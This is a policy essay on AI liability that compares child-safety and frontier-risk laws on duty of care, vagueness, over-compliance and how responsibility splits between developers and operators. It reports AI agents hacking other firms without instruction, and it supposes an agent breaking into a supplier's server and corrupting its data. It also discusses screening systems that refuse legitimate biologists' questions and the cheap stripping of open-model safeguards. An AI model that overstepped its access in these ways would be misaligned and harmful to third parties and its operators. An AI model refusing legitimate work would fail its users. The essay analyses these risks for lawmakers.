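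The UK Online Safety Act and the general duty in Adam's Law both centre on assessing a risk and then reducing it. A chatbot company challenging Adam's Law would probably cite the 2024 decision. California could answer that the company would be assessing its own product, not judging other people's posts. That answer would be stronger if courts follow the judge in *Garcia*, who was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

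A duty to assess catastrophic risk is further from the court's concern, since a developer can assess whether a model could help someone make a virus without deciding which lawful opinions might upset a child. But laws that require developers to publish their risk assessments could also face a challenge. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts may apply a lenient test when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. A developer could argue that an estimate of catastrophic risk is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

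A law can also face legal challenges because of whom it covers. American courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech by its subject, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Federal trial judges in Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Arkansas and Utah found that social-media laws singled out speech in this way. Mississippi's law, for example, covered sites for social interaction but not those for news, sports or shopping.

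In March the Ninth Circuit rejected that objection to California's design code, at least for now. A business can fall under the Act just because many children use it, whatever it publishes, so the Act might cover Lyft or Peloton. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law rather than one application, but its evidence was mainly about companies that publish content. The court therefore lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole and against its age-estimation rule, without deciding that either was constitutional. A lawyer for NetChoice promised "a full showing" next time, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*. Mondaq notes that California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round, so the Act may stay unenforced for some time.

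Appeal courts have recently ruled more favorably for the states than trial judges did. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the design code, points out in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the Ninth Circuit also upheld California's law on addictive feeds in September 2025. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a hostile collection of blog posts, Masnick and Gellis blame moral panic for that ruling.

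KOSA's definition of an online platform as a forum for users' content is close to the definitions that trial judges rejected. Frontier AI laws avoid this problem because they select developers by computing power and revenue, which don't depend on what anyone says.

### Did SB 1047 require proof of safety?

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called that "virtually impossible" in a letter. Brookings compared this claim with the bill and found it wrong. When the letter came out, the bill required reasonable assurance, not certainty. It also covered only critical harms, so developers didn't need to predict whether somebody would use a model to write spam or cheat in an exam.

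Brookings checked other claims too:

- Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In fact, the bill at that stage required developers to submit safety protocols under penalty of perjury, and perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows is false. The legislature later replaced this with civil liability for lying.
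- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, claimed that the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model, regardless of cost. The bill applied only if training cost more than $100 million or fine-tuning more than $10 million.
- The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers can't switch off copies that other people hold. Brookings considers this a fairer reading, because a June draft was ambiguous. The final text covered only models that the developer controlled.

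Brookings thinks the claim that the bill required proof was probably one reason legislators removed "reasonable assurance" from it. If so, they weakened the standard partly in response to a requirement the bill never contained.

The critics' better complaint was that nobody knew how much testing and protection would be enough. Brookings accepts that it is hard to discover everything a model can do and that good practice is still developing. Publishing weights is the clearest example. Brookings reports that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find it careless to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, but a developer could not tell from the bill what level of danger would make publication careless.

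This uncertainty probably would not have made SB 1047 unconstitutionally vague. The bill listed the harms and the main considerations for judging care, and it applied only to companies that could afford good lawyers. Ordinary negligence law already raises the same question about publishing weights, but SB 1047 would have made it more urgent by letting the attorney general ask a court to stop a release.

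### What firms did in Britain and at Character.AI

Predictions about over-compliance can be compared with what firms have done. Britain's children's duties took effect in July 2025, and American chatbot companies have faced lawsuits and new laws since then.

| Action | What the law required | Required or precautionary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography sites checked British users' ages | Highly effective age checks | Required |
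| Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating AI models, blocked British users | Compliance, if it served Britain | Precautionary, since it could have complied |
| X hid a clip from Gaza from users who had not proved their age | Protecting children from depictions of serious violence | Not required, but caution and error look the same from outside |
| A London cycling forum announced that it would close | A risk assessment and proportionate measures | Precautionary |
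| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | No law in force required this | Not required, but the motive is unclear |

The clip from Gaza was one of several posts that BBC reporters found behind age checks in the first week. It showed a man searching rubble for his relatives and contained no bodies or graphic images. X lifted the restriction after the BBC asked about it. Someone at X may have decided to hide anything related to war, or its software may have misclassified the clip. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and there is no reliable count of how much lawful material platforms have hidden by mistake.

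The cycling forum is weaker evidence than campaigners sometimes suggest. Its founder announced in December 2024 that it would close because of the duties on illegal content, which came into force before those on children's safety. The forum stayed open in the end. But the announcement shows that a law can frighten a volunteer even if it requires fairly little of small forums.

When it left Britain, Civitai blamed the burden of compliance, as small companies often do. The rule on age checks is one of the clearest in the British system, so vagueness explains little of Civitai's decision. A firm can understand a law and still withdraw because it doesn't want to pay for compliance.

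Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025. By then Megan Garcia had been suing it for a year, and Newsom had just vetoed AB 1064, which might have had much the same effect. SB 243 was about to take effect, but it didn't require operators to exclude minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It may have feared a jury, or concluded that long conversations with its characters were bad for teenagers however well its filters worked. If the second explanation is right, the ban was reasonable care. OpenAI faced a similar lawsuit but kept its teenage users and added parental controls, so legal pressure alone doesn't determine how a firm responds.

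### Over-compliance by a frontier developer

A frontier developer could over-comply by withholding the weights of a fairly safe model, or by training a model to refuse a vaccine researcher's questions about how viruses enter cells. No statutory duty of care has yet taken effect for frontier developers, so there is no direct evidence of how common such over-compliance would be under one.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Ordinary negligence law already covers developers, and several companies still publish the weights of capable models, so a general duty of care evidently doesn't end open release. A duty that officials could enforce before any harm occurred might discourage open release more.

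Developers also refuse some legitimate requests when no statute requires it. When Anthropic tested a screening system against chemical-weapons requests in early 2025, it reported that the system blocked more than 95 per cent of attempts to get around the model's safeguards and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At ten million conversations a day, that small increase would mean 38,000 extra refusals. Biologists probably receive more than their share, since their questions look most like an attacker's.

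A regulator could measure over-compliance by giving each model the same 1,000 questions from working biologists before and after a law takes effect. If refusals rose from 4 to 12 per cent while attackers' success rate stayed at 30 per cent, the biologists would have lost useful help with no gain in safety. If attackers' success rate instead fell to 5 per cent, the extra refusals might be justified, and the regulator could ask whether checking users' identities would have achieved the same result with fewer refusals.

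Developers could also challenge restrictions on publishing weights under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects computer source code as a form of expression, and a developer would argue the same for weights. But people write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn its developer's ideas.

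### Lists, codes, safe harbours and size thresholds

Closed lists of harms address most of the Ninth Circuit's objection. They suit frontier AI well because reasonable people agree that 100 deaths are a serious harm, while they disagree about whether a distracted child has suffered a material detriment. The last item on SB 1047's list, other grave harms of comparable severity, was the most open to a charge of vagueness, though the other three items would have helped a court interpret it. A list doesn't specify how much a developer must do to prevent the harms on it, which is the harder question.

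Codes of practice can answer that question for particular measures. A code could specify that a developer should give outside testers two weeks to defeat its safeguards before publishing a model's weights. Codes help less with individual decisions. X had Ofcom's children's code when it hid the clip from Gaza, but a code can't classify millions of posts, and the penalty for showing a child something harmful was much more obvious than any penalty for hiding something lawful. A code for AI developers should therefore also list what they need not refuse, such as textbook biology or help with repairing software.

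A safe harbour would do most to save the recovery forum in the earlier example, because the company could be nearly certain it was complying. For catastrophic risk, a presumption would be better, because the developer may know of dangers that the code doesn't cover. A developer that followed the code would be presumed careful unless officials showed that it had known, or should have known, that the code's measures were not enough. This would leave some uncertainty, mainly for firms whose own tests had produced worrying results.

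Size thresholds protect those least able to pay lawyers. SB 1047's cost thresholds exempted nearly all startups and academics, but Andreessen Horowitz misread them, which shows that a threshold reassures only people who understand it. KOSA makes little use of size. A platform with fewer than ten million monthly users would have 21 days instead of ten to answer a report of harm, but it would owe the same duty of care as Meta. Exempting small forums would meet EFF's concern about mental-health groups, but the exemption would also cover places like the suicide forum that Ofcom fined. A short checklist for small services, covering a basic risk assessment and a way to report dangerous posts, would take a volunteer a weekend and still give a regulator specific requirements to enforce.

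## Dividing the duty between model developers and the firms that build on them

Even a clear duty does little good if the law puts it on a firm that can't carry it out, and an AI product often has several firms behind it. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists the developer, the vendor that packages the model as a product, the business that uses the agent, and the employee who sets it to work, sometimes without telling the IT department.

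Child-safety laws usually bind the firm that deals with the child. This made sense for social media, because Meta writes Instagram's software and runs the service. For chatbots, this approach binds the operator, which may have built only the app around another company's model. The operator can find out a user's age, stores their conversations and controls the default settings.

Frontier AI laws bind the firm that trained the model. Thousands of apps may run on one model, and an attacker who fails with one app can try another. A safeguard in the model protects the public across all of those apps.

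### Knowledge and power

Both approaches apply the principle that responsibility should depend on who knows about the risk and who can reduce it. Legal economists call the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider" and argue that the law should make that party bear the cost of the accident.

The duty is hard to divide because the firm that knows about a risk may not be the one that can reduce it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often stops referring suicidal users to a crisis line after about 200 messages. The operator of a companion app built on the model could run a separate check on long conversations for a few thousand dollars a month, but it doesn't know about the problem. The developer does, but it doesn't know which of its customers serve teenagers.

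A duty that followed the principle would therefore have to require developers and operators to share information. Developers would tell operators about known weaknesses, and operators would report failures back. As in negligence law, a firm would be treated as knowing what it should have found out.

### The component-parts doctrine and Google

Courts have dealt with the same problem in physical products. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the component-parts doctrine in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Under this doctrine, a supplier can be liable for harm from a finished product if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. For example, a firm that supplies cracked brake discs is liable whichever car they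 go into. If the discs are sound but too weak for a particular lorry, the firm is liable only if it helped to design them into that lorry.

Megan Garcia argued in her suit over Character.AI that Google had supplied a component. Character.AI's founders had built a language model called LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

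The judge held that Google would not be a supplier if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and the judge thought this was enough. The judge cited Google's cloud services and specialised chips as evidence that it substantially participated. Garcia alleged that there would have been no product without them. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner.

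The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge, not just carelessness. The judge thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew the product was defective. Google's help also went beyond routine business services, because it had tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs.

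Google denied making the Character.AI app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The case settled before anyone had to prove the allegations.

Google's alleged research on LaMDA is a better reason to hold the company responsible than its cloud services, because a company that rents out chips can cut off a customer but cannot make the customer's chatbot flirt less with users.

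A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers would be in a stronger position than Google. The judge contrasted Google with a seat manufacturer that had designed its seats jointly with a carmaker. An earlier court had decided that this joint work was not substantial participation. A claimant suing such a developer would therefore usually have to show that the model itself was defective. Unfortunately, the doctrine also gives developers a reason not to help customers build their apps, because that help might make an app safer but could also make the developer liable for it.

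### Operators and modifiers

SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, avoids these arguments by binding the operator, which it defines as whoever makes a companion-chatbot platform available to users in the state. A developer is an operator if it runs its own companion chatbot, but not if it only sells access to its model.

SB 1047 started with the original developer, whose duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A firm that fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular purpose) would have become a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on computing power and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Calvin explains that no agency could have changed the $10 million figure, and that a firm would have had to exceed it through its own spending. A start-up that spent $2 million on a model would not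 have become a developer even if a previous owner had already spent $9 million on it.

The EU AI Act also distinguishes between firms that develop models and firms that modify them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's. The Act requires the original developer to give firms that build on its model documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, which the companion app's operator lacked in the earlier example.

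Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply, but they don't measure how dangerous a change to a model is. Brookings put the cost of stripping an open model's safeguards at less than $2.50, about a four-millionth of SB 1047's threshold.

### Two federal bills

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define modification of an AI system by what was changed. It would make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning about its risks. They would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they distributed it. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in a system, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that it never chose a dangerous capability. However, the definition covers only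 characteristics the developer intended or knew about.

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it intentionally misused the system or made a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk would not count, so a deployer could add a filter without taking on the developer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Rachel Ventura, has a similar rule.

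A court would have to dismiss any other deployer from the case on request if the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money from the developer. This departs from the principle, because a small business might have to pay for a flaw it could not have found. But victims would have somebody to sue, and businesses would have a reason to avoid suppliers that might disappear.

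Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* why the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such attacks badly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim not to have known it might happen.

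The bill would set different liability tests for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so in practice the operator itself would have to be reckless.

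These legal tests follow the principle quite closely. A developer can test for hacking skills, so the bill would judge it by what it had reason to know. A customer usually can't, so it would be liable only for ignoring a danger it was aware of. Since almost any frontier model now has some hacking ability, most cases against developers would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, notes that leaders of AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may fail. Customers can read those warnings, so they would find it harder to deny knowing about the danger.

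Neither bill has become law. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### A companion app built on another firm's model

Suppose a nine-person start-up builds a companion app on a frontier developer's model. It spends $3,000 fine-tuning the model on romantic dialogue, using a service the developer offers to all its customers. The developer's tests have shown that the model's crisis referrals become unreliable in long conversations, but the developer hasn't told anyone. A 15-year-old girl, who gave her true age when she signed up, tells the companion that she wants to hurt herself. The companion encourages her, and she hurts herself.

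The developer knew about the weakness and could have retrained the model or warned its customers. The start-up knew about the girl and could have checked messages for signs of self-harm or kept minors out of romantic conversations.

SB 243 binds only the start-up. If the start-up had no working suicide protocol, it broke the law, and the developer's silence would be no defense. Under the EU AI Act, the start-up's $3,000 of fine-tuning is far too little to make it a provider of the model. The developer had to document the model's limitations, so its silence may be a breach. SB 1047 and the AI Agent Accountability Act would not apply, because one girl's injury isn't a critical harm and no hacking was involved.

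Under the AI LEAD Act, the girl could sue the developer for failing to warn about a risk it knew of. The start-up's position is less clear. Its fine-tuning was probably not a substantial modification, because the developer had authorised it. But the start-up also wrote the app, which probably counts as an AI system under the bill's broad definition. If so, the start-up is a developer too and owes reasonable care in the app's design. If a court disagreed, it would have to dismiss the start-up from the case, even though the start-up had the girl's age and her messages. Congress could avoid that result by giving deployers their own duty of reasonable care.

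If the developer had instead sent every customer a clear warning and a free tool for checking long conversations, and the start-up had ignored both, most of the responsibility would shift to the start-up, though SB 243 would treat the two cases alike.

### A customer's agent attacks a supplier

Suppose a furniture retailer has set up an agent on a frontier developer's platform. An employee asks the agent to find out why 300 deliveries are late, gives it open internet access and turns off a setting that makes it ask permission before running code. The agent finds a password a supplier has left exposed, enters the supplier's server and corrupts its order database, costing the supplier $4 million. The developer had published a test result showing that the agent bypassed access controls in 2 per cent of difficult tasks.

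The developer knew the risk best, but the retailer could have read about it. The retailer could have prevented the attack at almost no cost by not changing one setting. The developer could have prevented it by limiting the sites that an unsupervised agent can reach, or by having a second system block suspicious actions. Neither could have relied on a person watching every step. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail.

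The AI LEAD Act would work badly here. The supplier could sue the developer for careless design, and would probably argue that the permission setting should have been impossible to turn off. But the retailer, which could have prevented the harm most easily, would not be liable under the Act, because it had only changed a setting that the developer provided and had not intended any misuse. The supplier could still sue the retailer for negligence under state law, which the bill would displace only where the two conflict. According to Dickinson Wright, the retailer could not defend itself by blaming the agent, because the law treats software as the tool of whoever uses it.

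The AI Agent Accountability Act would cover both firms. The developer evidently knew that its agent could hack, so a court would consider whether an optional permission setting was a reasonable safeguard. The retailer would probably be reckless if the employee had read the test result and turned off the setting anyway. If nobody at the retailer had read it, the firm would be careless but probably not reckless, so it would not be liable under this bill.

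| Rule | Who is bound: companion app | Who is bound: retailer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | The start-up | Nobody |
| SB 1047, final text | Nobody | The developer, but only for attacks on a far larger scale |
| EU AI Act's rules on models | The developer, to document limitations | The developer, to document limitations and reduce large-scale cyber risks |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer and probably the start-up | The developer |
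| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody | The developer, and the retailer if it was reckless |

### Contracts that move liability downstream

Firms can also divide responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large, unnamed AI provider has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't bind the girl or the supplier, who never agreed to it, but a developer could use it to resist a claim from its customer. If the contract also includes an indemnity (a promise to reimburse), the customer may have to repay whatever the developer pays a victim.

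If a developer's customers bear all the losses from a flaw in its model, nobody may have a reason to fix it. Suppose a flaw causes $5 million of harm a year, spread evenly across 1,000 customers, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The developer saves nothing by fixing the flaw, while each customer loses only $5,000 a year and can't fix the model. The customers could in theory pool the money for the repair, but most don't know the flaw exists. And if a customer is too small to pay a large claim, some of the loss stays with the victim.

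The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they waived rights or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm the product caused. It doesn't mention indemnities from deployers to developers, so a developer could argue that an indemnity doesn't limit liability because the victim still gets paid. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could easily amend the bill to rule it out.

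Other contract terms can help. A developer might require companion apps to check users' ages and report crises, and cut off access for apps that don't. A start-up can meet these requirements, and the developer still has to fix its own model.

### Models that the developer can't withdraw

Developers cannot control a model's weights after publishing them, and several people may alter the model before it causes harm. Experts told a congressional panel that this makes it harder to establish who is liable, according to *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026).

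Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws. A hobbyist removes its safeguards for a few dollars and posts the altered model online. A hosting company sells access to it, and a customer uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital.

The hobbyist would fall far below the thresholds for modifiers in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines. Under SB 1047, the original developer's duty of care would still have covered the altered copy. But Calvin points out that the developer would not be responsible if the criminal could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, because the published model would not then have "materially enabled" the harm.

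Surprisingly, the AI LEAD Act might let the hosting company leave the case, even though it could have checked its customers and closed the criminal's account. Removing safeguards from open models is cheap and common, so the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. Under the bill's wording, the hobbyist's change would therefore not be a substantial modification, and the developer could not use it as a defence to strict liability. The hosting company would be a deployer that had not modified the model and probably had not intended to misuse it, so it would leave the case if the developer was in court and able to pay.

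It would make more sense to assign duties according to what each firm still controls. The developer should do more testing before it publishes the model, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards. A company that hosts the model for others should take over the monitoring that the developer would have done on its own servers. A person who runs the model at home has no host to monitor them, so the developer has to consider such use when deciding whether to publish.

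## Writing a child-safety duty for catastrophic risk

Two federal proposals from 2026 would have given AI developers a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-wrote KOSA, reused much of its wording in an AI bill, but only to protect chatbot users. A separate group of senators discussed a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, but their talks stalled, apparently before they published any text.

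### Blackburn's AI bill

Title I of Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a U.S. Senate discussion draft released on March 18, 2026, would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of their products to prevent and mitigate harms to users. The duty would apply only where a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harms and that the chatbot contributed to them.

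Both tests come from KOSA. Title I even uses KOSA's term for the services it regulates. It lets state attorneys general sue a "covered platform", although Title I concerns chatbot developers and doesn't define the term.

Unlike KOSA, Blackburn's Title I protects users of any age, lets state attorneys general enforce its duty of care, and doesn't list the harms the duty covers. Without that list, a developer couldn't tell whether the duty covers hurt feelings as well as suicide, at least until the FTC wrote the minimum-safeguard rules that Title I requires. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), calls the duty vague.

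Title I would do little about catastrophic risk, because it doesn't protect strangers whom a chatbot's user attacks.

Title VI deals with catastrophic risk separately. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office, the Energy Department would run a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or use as weapons. Developers would have to take part, supply information on request and meet the programme's requirements before deploying a system. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) puts the fine for failing to take part at no less than $1 million a day.

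Title I requires a developer to take reasonable care, while Title VI requires it to cooperate with an evaluation. The summary includes no level of risk at which a developer that cooperates would have to withhold a system.

A December 2025 outline from Senator Blackburn's office also separated the two subjects. It would have required large frontier developers to write and implement protocols for catastrophic risk, much as California's SB 53 does, but the March draft's table of contents lists no such section. The office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the duty of care under "Protecting Children" and the evaluation programme under "Protecting Communities", next to the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

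Title VII comes closer to treating the two kinds of harm alike. Barnes & Thornburg lists psychological anguish, physical injury and property damage among the harms it covers. The title would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, but only after they have been harmed.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on September 11 that the Senate negotiators' proposal would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". She cited two unnamed Senate aides for this requirement. The bill would cover only the most advanced models. It would let the government block the release of unsafe ones, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

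The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cited an unnamed aide and an unnamed lobbyist as saying that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. A longer copy of the same report, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), says the secretary could also send government auditors to test products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable".

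The power to demand proof could matter more than the definition. Under KOSA, the FTC would have to show that a platform was careless. If developers instead had to show that they were careful, gaps in the evidence would count against them, as they do against employers under Britain's workplace safety law. The reports don't make clear whether a developer that failed to persuade the secretary would be in breach or only face an audit.

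On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests and that no bill text had appeared. President Trump said the same day that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the election.

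No text or committee action on the duty seems to have followed by early December. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Work has continued on other bills. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

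### Should one law cover both?

Some child-safety advocates think the same measures could both protect children and reduce larger risks. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* quotes Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, who compares AI models to car seats, which must be tested before children use them. He prefers the original version of AB 1064, the vetoed California chatbot bill, because it would have required a safety audit. Weiss expects that testing a product for any harm it could do would also help people other than its child users.

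The comparison supports a requirement to test, but it is less useful for deciding what the test should be. A crash test reproduces a familiar kind of accident and has a pass mark. Testers can imitate a suicidal teenager's long conversation with a chatbot fairly well, but a test of whether a model helps with weapons needs specialists, secrecy and a decision about how much help is too much.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favours safety by design over regulating particular harms because it copes better with risks nobody has thought of yet. She adds that adults would benefit too, since they are as vulnerable to flattery and manipulation as children. Her argument is a good reason to extend a chatbot duty to adult users, but it doesn't cover people who never use the product, because a chatbot that doesn't flatter its users can still help an attacker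 harm other people.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". For example, a child-safety law might require a company to delete a teenager's conversations after 30 days, while a catastrophic-risk law might require it to keep records for six months to identify attackers. A company that didn't know a user's age couldn't be sure of obeying both. Brundage would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children as one part.

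The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's report on chatbots, takes the opposite view in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*. It objects that Blackburn's chatbot duty copies KOSA's vague language, and that packaging KOSA with unrelated proposals hinders proper debate about either. But a separate duty over catastrophic risk could be just as vague, so ITIF's objections amount to an argument for specific rules on each subject.

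Weiss also credits concern about children with making safety part of the conversation about AI. Transformer cites a finding that 90 per cent of Americans want Congress to prioritise protecting children from AI harms over the industry's growth. But the two causes can compete for time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a markup, a committee session for amending and voting on bills, before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

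### KOSA's sentence rewritten

KOSA requires covered platforms to take reasonable care over design features to prevent seven listed harms to minors, if the harm is foreseeable and the feature contributes to it. The illustrative version below adapts that duty to catastrophic risk. Nobody has proposed it in Congress.

> A frontier developer shall exercise reasonable care in deciding how to train, test, secure, use and release a frontier model, to prevent and mitigate the listed harms to any person, where a reasonable and prudent person would agree that:
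>
> (1) a developer that had tested the model properly could reasonably have foreseen a harm of that kind; and
>
> (2) the decision could materially increase the risk of that harm.

The listed harms are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, caused by a cyberattack, a model acting outside its developer's control, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

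The duty would apply to frontier developers instead of KOSA's covered platforms. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a usable definition from Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework: a firm that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a laboratory that has a dangerous model but no customers. As in KOSA, the duty would fall on a firm that can change the product. But KOSA also applies to small platforms, while this definition excludes small developers, hosting companies and people who modify a published model. The law would need another rule giving hosts and modifiers a duty over whatever they control.

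In the adapted "design feature" clause, the duty applies to a decision about the model, which the firm still chose and can change. But the clause loses the measurable limit in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). A platform can test whether autoplay increases minors' use, but no developer can run an experiment to see which security policy prevents more pandemics. To give the duty firmer limits, the law would also need to set minimum tests, which a regulator would update.

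The list of harms stays closed, so developers know which dangers the duty concerns. Its size thresholds come from Anthropic's draft bill. That draft leaves out nuclear weapons, although Cruz, in a post that Rozen quotes, described his own aim as addressing "biological or nuclear threats". Any closed list will miss some harms. This one wouldn't cover a financial market crash caused by AI trading systems working as their developers intended. A regulator could have the power to add harms, and Congress could have 60 days to reject each addition.

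A catastrophic-risk clause would replace "minors" with "any person", so it would protect people at risk whether or not they use the product. A developer can't ask strangers their ages or give them safer default settings, so it can't adapt the product to everyone it must protect. The clause would also have to drop KOSA's exception for minors who deliberately search for content. Attackers nearly always ask for what they want, so that exception would excuse the developer in most cases of misuse. SB 1047's exception for information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere would work better, because it covers textbook biology but not help with a weapon.

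Under KOSA, foreseeability depends on what the platform itself could reasonably have foreseen, and under the illustrative clause it depends on what a developer that had tested properly could have foreseen. Both leave that judgement to an outsider. Records of past injuries make harm to children easy to foresee, but the clause cannot rely on similar records for catastrophic harm. The statute would therefore need to state that neither the lack of an earlier catastrophe nor the attacker's anonymity is a defence. It could also require the developer to record, before release, how likely it thinks each listed harm is and why.

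The phrase "contributing factor" works in KOSA because a feature affects many teenagers and a platform can measure the effect. In a single attack, almost any help could count as a contributing factor, including a model correcting the attacker's spelling. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), another child-safety bill, uses the stricter phrase "proximately caused" in its definition of covered harm, which would make it easier for a frontier developer to blame the attacker alone. A "material increase in risk" standard falls between the two. As in KOSA, the firm's conduct need not be the only cause, but the standard is narrower.

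Suppose a trained biologist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous virus with a search engine and a 1 in 100 chance with a new model. The model makes success ten times as likely, which is clearly material. If another published model already gives him a 1 in 110 chance, the new one adds very little. Counting other published models seems fair to a single developer, but if five firms publish equally capable models in the same month, each can argue that the other four made its own release harmless. An extra rule would exclude from the comparison any model that its own developer released carelessly.

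### Stolen weights, an escaped agent and a published model

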